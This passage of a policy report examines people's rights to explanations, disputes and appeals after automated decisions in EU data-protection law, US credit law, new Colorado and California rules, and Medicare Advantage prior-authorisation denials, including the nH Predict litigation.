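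The agency asked whether it was enough that it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it was not, because the right to an explanation requires a concrete automated decision that significantly affected the person. Five years after the man's request, the court set aside the judgment in his favour.

The wording of Article 15(1)(h) supports this reading, but it makes explanations hard to get for people who don't know a decision was made. CK knew because the phone company told her that her credit was the problem. An online shopper who isn't offered payment by invoice may not know that software removed the option, or that a score was the reason. The shop knows this, but the agency may know only that the shop asked for a score. The shopper has to get the shop to confirm the decision before she can make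 the agency explain it. In the United States, by contrast, someone refused credit is supposed to receive a notice without asking.

According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof held in a second ruling the same day that general economic statistics do not become personal data merely because an agency uses them in its scoring algorithm. People therefore cannot obtain them through the ordinary right of access. An agency may still have to explain the role of these statistics in a specific automated decision, since the CJEU described the "logic involved" as covering the use of both personal data and other data.

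There is little systematic evidence on what people receive when they ask for an explanation. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making*, Dexe and colleagues (2022) recruited insurance customers who asked 26 companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. The researchers found shortcomings and omissions in the answers. They also thought that differences between the language versions of the GDPR could lead companies to interpret their duties differently, a problem the CJEU later addressed. The study is small and predates the ruling, and setting a premium is not always an automated decision under Article 22. Repeating the study would be a good way to find out whether explanations have improved.

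### Article 86 of the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank may avoid it if an employee genuinely considers each refusal, even if the software's output weighs heavily. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

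The duty applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The covered systems include those for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and assessing claims for essential public benefits. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so someone refused a loan can go to the bank instead of the software company.

Article 86 offers less in other ways. It gives her no right to obtain her data or contest the decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. It also covers only AI systems. The invented lender's simple formula, which a person wrote, would probably not qualify as one, although it can refuse a loan just as an AI system can.

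The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, two sets of changes to EU digital law. The AI set would postpone the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional agreement on this set on 7 May 2026.

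The Commission's proposal would leave Article 86 and its start date unchanged, but it would delay the rules that define a high-risk system, on which the article depends. Under that text, from August 2026 a person could ask for an explanation, and a company could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Relying on the GDPR is safer for someone affected by a decision made without human involvement.

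The other part of the Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed to rewrite the opening of Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so it would mainly affect when a company may automate one.

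The change may not survive the negotiations. On 20 February 2026 the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The European Parliament must also agree before any change becomes law. The Datenschutzbehörde predicted in December 2025, in its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), that the negotiations over the GDPR would take at least two to three years. If it is right, the current Article 22 will remain in force for people like CK until at least the end of 2027.

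## Credit denial notices in the United States and the right to dispute data

Lenders in the United States must notify people whom they refuse credit, and must give their reasons either at once or when asked. Two federal statutes govern this notification, which is called an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants to the lender's reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) entitles them to see the credit report that the lender used and to a procedure for correcting it. Neither statute gives them a general right to have anyone review the refusal itself.

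### What the lender has to tell her

Suppose the lender with the misplaced zero is American, and its record shows a debt of $18,000 for an applicant who owes $1,800. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gives the lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell her the outcome. A denial notice must state either the reasons or her right to request them. If it doesn't give the reasons, she has 60 days to request them, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

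A lender must give specific reasons for denying credit. It cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score, according to the regulation as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal one. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

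Her notice might therefore give a single reason, "amount of debt", with no figure. Since she owes only $1,800, she would probably suspect a mistake. Another applicant might owe $9,000 but have a record that also shows $18,000. If his record were correct, he would score 610 and get the loan, but "amount of debt" sounds plausible to him, so he has no particular reason to look further.

Regulation B applies whether software or a person made the decision. A lender might avoid the European right to an explanation by having an employee consider each refusal, but it cannot avoid Regulation B that way. If software refuses the applicant before anyone reads her file, the reasons the lender gives must come from the factors that the software scored. If her score falls into a grey band between approval and refusal, and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the employee's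 review.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

A scoring model usually comes with a list of standard reasons, each with a number called a reason code, and the lender's software picks the codes for each refusal. For models that award points, the CFPB commentary accepts two ways of picking them. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, which is calculated either from applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or from all applicants.

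The first lender's formula has only one factor, so take a second lender that scores four factors and requires 200 points.

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 50 | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Payment record | 50 | 62 | 12 | 80 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Recent applications | 45 | 45 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
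| Total | 165 | 202 | 37 | 235 | 70 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces debt and payment record. The second produces payment record and length of credit history, leaving out debt, which ranks third. The lists differ because people who barely pass at this lender tend to have low debts and short, imperfect credit histories, so a high debt stands out when the applicant is compared with them. A weak payment record stands out more when the comparison is with all applicants.

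The lender's method can determine whether she finds an error. Suppose her debt figure has a misplaced zero, and the correct figure would earn her 70 points instead of 30. Her total would then be 205, enough to pass, so the error alone caused the refusal. If the lender used the second method and listed only two reasons, it would not mention debt. She would check her payment record, find it accurate and probably conclude that the lender was right. A list of four reasons would include debt under either method.

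The commentary forbids creditors to leave out a principal reason, but the method they use determines which reasons count as principal. Neither method shows the applicant what change would have altered the result, whereas a counterfactual explanation would.

Both methods also assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so no such points exist, and the lender has to estimate each factor's influence with a tool such as LIME or SHAP. The commentary allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of these two, but there seems to be no way to test that similarity when neither can run on the model.

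### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB addressed such models in two circulars. The first, Circular 2022-03, concerned lenders whose models are too complicated for them to know why an applicant was refused credit. The bureau announced in May 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a law firm's summary, notes that this applied even when the model prevented the lender from identifying the reasons accurately. Such a lender could not lawfully use the model to refuse credit.

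The CFPB's sample forms contain a checklist of common reasons. In the second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using artificial intelligence could not rely on this checklist when none of its entries accurately described the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, ticking a general box such as "purchasing history" would probably not be enough.

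The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

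The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on the circulars, which only interpreted existing law. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its commentary still requires the lender to disclose the actual ones, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. Neither contains an exception for complex models. An applicant can still make the same argument in court, but she can no longer cite a current statement by the federal regulator to support it.

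### What the rule of April 2026 changed

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. The rule does not change adverse action notices or the duty to retain records, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer law centre that strongly opposes the rule.

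The amendment changes what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. Regulation B used to recognise disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender either had no adequate business justification or could have used a less harmful alternative. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB states that ECOA does not recognise this kind of liability. Under the new text, a neutral criterion that stands in for race is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people because of race.

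A denial notice might cite the applicant's rental history. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rental and employment records can act as proxies for protected characteristics in lending. Before July, the applicant could have argued that the factor excluded a protected group without good reason. Now she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, and the evidence of that is likely to be in the lender's files.

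Applicants can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other credit under some state laws. Courts may also reject the bureau's reading of ECOA. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in the federal court in Washington to have the rule set aside, though NCLC notes that the alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

### Getting the credit report and disputing it

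If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also requires the notice to name the credit bureau that supplied the report, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and tell the applicant that she can obtain the report and dispute it. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must give the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains that she has 60 days from receiving the notice to request a free copy of the report.

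These key factors explain the credit score, not the lender's refusal, so they do not satisfy ECOA. An applicant may receive two lists of reasons that do not match, and both may be accurate.

Suppose she opens the report and finds the $18,000. She writes to the credit bureau, enclosing a statement from her bank. The bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the company that supplied the figure, and 30 days in all to investigate at no charge. It can take 15 more if she sends further information during that time. It must correct or delete an item that proves wrong, and delete one it cannot verify. It then has five business days to send her the result. If the bureau sides with the supplier, she can add a short statement to the file and can also sue.

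The applicant has access to the evidence, which few people in the earlier cases had. She can see the actual figure and prove it wrong, and the credit bureau must correct or delete it if nobody can verify it.

The dispute procedure works only if the mistake is in the credit report. Suppose instead that the report correctly shows $1,800 and the lender's clerk added the zero. The bureau would find nothing to correct, and the FCRA gives her no procedure for disputing what the lender typed. She would have to work out that the lender had used a different figure, and the notice need not include that figure. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out a similar gap for rental records, where the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the records. She can dispute records that came from a credit bureau, but if the landlord sent them directly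 to the lender, she can ask what kind of information it was and the dispute procedure does not apply.

Winning the dispute does not get the applicant the loan. If she asks, the credit bureau must tell anyone who received her report in the previous six months that it has deleted the item, but the lender does not have to act on that notice. Many lenders will reconsider if asked, though the usual step is to apply again. She has successfully contested the data, but for the decision she is left with what amounts to recourse, a second application, even though the first refusal was wrong. The correction also does not restore a house or a lower interest rate she lost in the meantime.

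Suing the lender might not help her either, because ECOA lets her sue over discrimination or a missing notice, not over an honest typing error.

### How disputes end

The best baseline for errors in credit reports is still a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, published in early 2013. Researchers recruited 1,001 people from a random sample of those with credit files. They reviewed nearly 3,000 credit reports from all three national credit bureaus with the participants and helped them identify errors that might affect their scores. The participants then filed disputes in the ordinary way, and the researchers obtained new scores after the corrections.

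| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk tier | about 52 | 5% |

In the FTC's study, 79% of participants who found an error had something changed, compared with 21% of all participants. The first figure is an overturn rate, and the second is an estimate of how common errors are. The FTC could measure both because it started with a random sample rather than with people who had complained. The 21% is imprecise because credit bureaus must delete what they cannot verify, so some deleted items may have been true, and because some participants probably missed errors.

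The 79% figure also does not cover people who dispute alone, because the participants had a trained helper. In a follow-up published in 2015, the FTC reinterviewed 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed that at least some of the information was wrong.

Later figures come from consumer complaints to the CFPB, which differ from disputes. In January 2022 the CFPB reported that in 2021 the three national credit bureaus had provided relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints covered by its review, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The fall might reflect worse treatment of consumers, more unfounded complaints, or both.

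Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The CFPB blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. Errors are unlikely to have doubled in a year, but it is impossible to tell how many complaints were justified without knowing their outcomes. Outsiders will also find it harder to judge for themselves, because the bureau announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what went wrong, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

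Few experiments have tested whether information of this kind leads people to act. The closest large one, by Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman, involved more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Emails prompting borrowers to view their credit scores reduced late payments. This is evidence about recourse, since the borrowers changed their own behaviour. No comparable experiment appears to have tested whether adverse action notices make people more likely to check a report or dispute an error. A large lender could easily run one by randomly adding the recorded figures to half of its notices and counting the mistakes that applicants report.

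### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

Under the FCRA, a company that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people and sells reports on them for use in lending, insurance or hiring can be a consumer reporting agency, with the same duties as a credit bureau. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, a hiring software company, in a California state court, arguing that its scores are consumer reports.

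They say that Eightfold collects information about applicants, rates each from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job, and passes the ratings to employers without telling the applicants. Eightfold disputes this and says it uses data that applicants chose to share or that its customers supplied.

Much depends on whether Eightfold or the employer evaluates the applicants. If Eightfold assembles profiles from its own sources and sells employers its assessment, it looks much like a credit bureau. If it only supplies software that employers use to sort their own applicants' CVs, it looks more like a company that makes spreadsheet software. A 2024 CFPB circular on background dossiers and algorithmic hiring scores interpreted the FCRA broadly, but the CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, eight months before the suit.

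If the applicants are right, people in their position would get better notice than refused borrowers, who are notified only after the refusal. An employer must get a job applicant's written permission before obtaining a consumer report about her, and must send her a copy and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of it. She can then object while the job is still open.

She would still have no appeal against the rejection, because the employer must give her the report but need not change its decision. Her right to dispute the report is also limited. A wrong employment date is a factual error, but a rating of 2 out of 5 is a judgement that may follow correctly from that date. The FCRA has no general exemption for trade secrets, but it lets agencies leave out risk scores and other predictors when they show a person her file. An agency could rely on that exception to withhold the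 rating, although the employer's copy of the report should contain the rating if that is what the employer bought.

### Colorado and California from January 2027

Two states are about to require notices for decisions well beyond credit, and one of them adds a provision that federal credit law lacks. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which repealed the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted at the time that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI might delay the new law. As of early December, the new law was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

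Businesses must comply from the same day with California's rules on automated decision-making, which were made under the state's privacy act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also covers insurance and essential public services, but exempts many insurers and health-care organisations that other rules already govern.

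| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Software output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Software decides without real human involvement |
| Notice beforehand | A prominent public notice is enough | Notice at or before the collection of data, describing how the system works |
| Information afterwards | Within 30 days, unprompted: the decision, the software's role and the person's rights | On request: how the system used her data, its output and the outcome |
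| Human review | On request, where commercially reasonable | The business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions |
| Trade secrets | The organisation may withhold them but must say so | The business may withhold them |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |

California requires fuller information, including the system's specific output for the person, but from fewer organisations. Its rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 people or households. The rules also do not apply if an employee who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. The rights to opt out and appeal have further exceptions, such as for some hiring tools that only assess ability to do the job and do not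 unlawfully discriminate.

California's rules mention lending, but they may matter less to a refused borrower than that suggests. The state's privacy act exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. The exemption covers much of what a bank collects from a loan applicant.

Colorado's law has no size threshold and is harder to avoid by adding a human reviewer. The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes a rule that presumes a software-generated score, rank or recommendation influenced a decision if the organisation looked at it before or while deciding. To rebut this presumption, an employer needs evidence that its recruiter had the time, information and authority to disagree with the score. In Europe and the UK, the affected person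 often has to establish that a decision was automated, whereas Colorado gives much of that work to the organisation, which has the records.

The state law would help the applicant with the misplaced zero considerably. Her lender's simple formula is covered because the law applies to any technology that computes a score from personal data to help make a decision, with exceptions such as calculators. The lender can combine the state notice with the federal one. She can then ask for instructions on how to obtain and correct her data, and for a human to reconsider the refusal. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider available and relevant primary evidence, such as her bank statement, and must not simply defer to the software. Under the state law, unlike federal law, the correction could lead directly to a new decision on her original application.

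Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. The statute requires less than this. On request, the lender must supply the types, categories and sources of the data, plus instructions for requesting the data itself under the state's privacy act. "Debt, from a credit bureau" would meet the first requirement without revealing the $18,000 figure.

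Job applicants may have more trouble. Colorado's privacy act normally excludes them. The new law lifts that exclusion for correcting data but does not mention access, so as written, it might give a rejected applicant a right to correct an entry without a clear right to see it. She also cannot demand corrections to opinions, predictions or scores.

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request for human review and also bring decisions about existing loans within the law. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes an August draft that reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, so that a company would have to justify refusing a review. It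 seems right to be strict about these denials. A bank deciding thousands of small credit card applications a day has a fair argument about cost, but that argument is much weaker when the decision leaves someone without a home.

The August draft also took up the idea behind the CFPB's first circular. Under the draft, an organisation that could not give the principal reasons for an adverse result would not have complied. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warned employers that they could not use a tool if its supplier could not provide those reasons.

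Colorado law protects trade secrets more than the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling does. The organisation must tell the person that it is withholding something, but the statute does not require it to show the material to a court or regulator that could assess the trade secret claim. The human reviewer may not see it either. The law requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the categories of inputs and the principal factors, without access to source code, model weights or other trade secrets. That is enough to catch a misplaced zero if the applicant supplies the correct figure, but it is of little use to someone who thinks the formula is unfair.

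An affected person cannot sue under the Colorado law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, an organisation generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if a fix is possible and it did not act knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. The Chamber's concern about certainty is reasonable, but the statement is also discouraging for a person whose lender makes an honest mistake and then ignores her request for a review.

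The law requires organisations to keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for three years. Its examples are version identifiers, logs of changes and documents about fixes; they do not include the inputs and output of a particular decision. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on the chances given to organisations to correct violations, but the law does not require anyone to count how many people asked for a human review or how many of them succeeded.

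## Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. The federal government collects figures from these insurers on how often human reviews succeed, a count that Colorado's law does not require. Patients who appeal against a refusal to cover care usually win, and they can win without seeing any software that the insurer used.

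### How a plan decides, and who hears an appeal

Medicare Advantage plans require prior authorisation for many expensive services, so a doctor must get the plan's approval before providing them. The doctor's office sends a request with medical records. The plan or its contractor compares the records with the coverage rules, then approves the request, denies it or approves part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

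Medicare Advantage plans can use software to approve simple requests immediately, pick out others for closer review, or predict how much care a patient will need. Predictions matter most after a hospital stay, when a patient may move to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. The plan decides whether to pay for the admission and, later, when to stop paying. A health professional must review any denial made on medical grounds, but a reviewer who has already seen a predicted discharge date may be inclined to agree with it.

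A patient, or her doctor on her behalf, first asks the plan to reconsider. If the plan denied the care as medically unnecessary, a physician who took no part in the denial must review the case. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent review entity, a company under contract to Medicare. Later appeals go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court. A patient whose plan ends a nursing facility stay gets a written notice and has a faster route, because she can appeal directly to a quality improvement organisation, which is also independent of the plan.

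### How few denials anyone tests

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered.

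These totals do not separate types of care. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits Medicare, obtained more detailed data for June 2024 from 19 companies. These companies insured about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds HHS OIG's figures for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with several serious conditions.

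The table shows what happened to every 1,000 denials.

| Care requested | Appealed | Reversed | Upheld | Never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 115 | 93 | 22 | 885 |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 180 | 171 | 9 | 820 |
| Rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 310 | 133 | 177 | 690 |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 360 | 130 | 230 | 640 |

Across all services, 885 of every 1,000 denials received no review from anyone outside the original decision. Appeals have become more common since 2019, when patients and doctors appealed 75 of every 1,000 denials.

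Appeal and reversal rates vary widely among insurers. CVS Health's patients appealed 19.9% of denials, and Kaiser's appealed 1.6%. Centene reversed 95.5% of the denials it reconsidered, and Kaiser reversed 51%. Comparing denial rates can mislead. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance required three times as many requests per member, so each insurer issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

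### Denials that met Medicare's own rules

For a 2022 report, HHS OIG drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials, appealed or not, that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the cases and concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, would probably have paid for the care.

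The inspectors projected 1,631 such denials among about 12,300 that week. That rate would have produced nearly 85,000 over the full year, according to the Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows*.

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* gives two main causes of these denials. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's rules. Others said requests lacked documents, although the reviewers found the patients' existing records sufficient.

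A federal rule has since addressed the first cause. Starting with 2024 coverage, plans must follow the same criteria as traditional Medicare and may add their own only where Medicare's are not fully established. The sample predates this rule, so the 13% figure may be out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the study.

### Why insurers reverse so many denials

Insurers say that reversals often result from missing paperwork. An industry spokesman quoted by Connole objected that the inspectors' 2026 reports gave no reasons for the denials and ignored cases in which a doctor's office later sent information missing from the first request. Some reversals surely happen this way, and the insurer may then have been right to refuse the first request. But missing documents do not easily explain why insurers reversed 95% of contested denials for nursing facilities and only 36% for long-term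 care hospitals, since doctors' offices presumably omit documents from both kinds of request.

Another explanation is selection, because patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. In 2019, patients appealed 75 of every 1,000 denials, and insurers reversed at least 60. If the inspectors' 13% applied to all denials, 130 of the 1,000 were wrong. Selection could fully explain the reversals only if all 60 were among those 130. Patients would then have appealed at least 46% of the wrong denials and at most 1.7% of the others, making them about 27 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial. Doctors know the coverage rules, so a large difference is plausible, but this one seems too large. Insurers probably reversed some denials that were defensible when they made them.

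Selection also does not explain some of the differences between insurers. If it were the main cause, the insurer with the fewest appeals should have the highest overturn rate, but Kaiser had the fewest appeals and the lowest overturn rate. Kaiser is unusual, though, because it generally runs its own hospitals. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. They appealed a smaller share of denials than their counterparts in Medicare Advantage and won far less often, though the services were different.

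KFF suggests a third explanation. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to independent review, and a loss there harms the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. An insurer that expects few appeals may be better off conceding them. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from the trade publication Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong or the company is not seriously defending its decisions. In either case, a patient who accepts such a denial gives up care that she would almost certainly have got by appealing.

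The number of reversals per 1,000 denials is more informative here than the overturn rate. It was 171 for nursing facilities, 133 for rehabilitation hospitals and 130 for long-term care hospitals, a much narrower range than their overturn rates of 95%, 43% and 36%. If the reversals were correct, at least 17% of nursing facility denials were wrong. The figures don't measure errors among the nursing facility denials that were not appealed, about 820 of every 1,000.

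Even a reversal does not undo all the harm. Initial denials delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital. The Medicare Rights Center notes that a plan may refuse a nursing facility but approve a lower level of care, such as home health services. Patients who accept that care instead of appealing are not counted in the appeal figures.

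HHS OIG recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot in 2026 to collect figures for each plan and service, and expects to require them from all plans in 2027.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, a contractor that manages post-acute care. Since July 2019 it has used nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how long she will need care after leaving hospital. NaviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests in the inspectors' data. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal.

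Those findings concern requests for admission, whereas the class action *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in November 2023, is mainly about stays that the company ended early. The plaintiffs' central allegation is that the company used a flawed program to deny care to older patients (Payerchin, 2023, *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*). They also allege that the program overrode physicians' decisions (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

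Social media posts in September 2026 claimed that the tool has a "90% error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the story dates from 2023. The figure is an overturn rate from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so by the plaintiffs' figures the 90% describes about two denials in every 1,000. The inspectors found a much higher appeal rate, 18% of denials, but they counted a different kind of decision. No court has found either of the plaintiffs' figures to be true.

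UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions and says the plaintiffs' requests for information rest on a "faulty premise". It has publicly described the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. Showing that nH Predict is accurate or inaccurate would therefore not settle the case.

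This affects what they may see. The company wanted to begin with the narrow question of whether software had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused in September 2025, as Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

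- how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions
- any savings on post-acute care that the company projected when it bought naviHealth
- the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend post-acute care
- the company's internal review of the tool, and government investigations of it

The company must also name the medical directors and care coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. But it may withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because the court was not persuaded that they are relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs can learn who used the tool and why, but cannot run it on a patient's file to check whether its estimate was reasonable. Some documents from this dispute were under temporary seal in February, according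 to the *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026).

The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not separate the effect of the software from that of the contractor. Becker's reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation hospitals. According to a company declaration in the case, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either, so something else must explain those denials.

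The plaintiffs want to recover part of their premiums. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid for a promised claims review they did not get. UnitedHealth replied with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, the court let it add this defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

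The judge also told both sides to propose new dates. Under the previous timetable, set by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify the class, and the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. William Hull, one of the named plaintiffs, has died, and the *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) is a request to let his executors take his place.

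### What patients hear about the software

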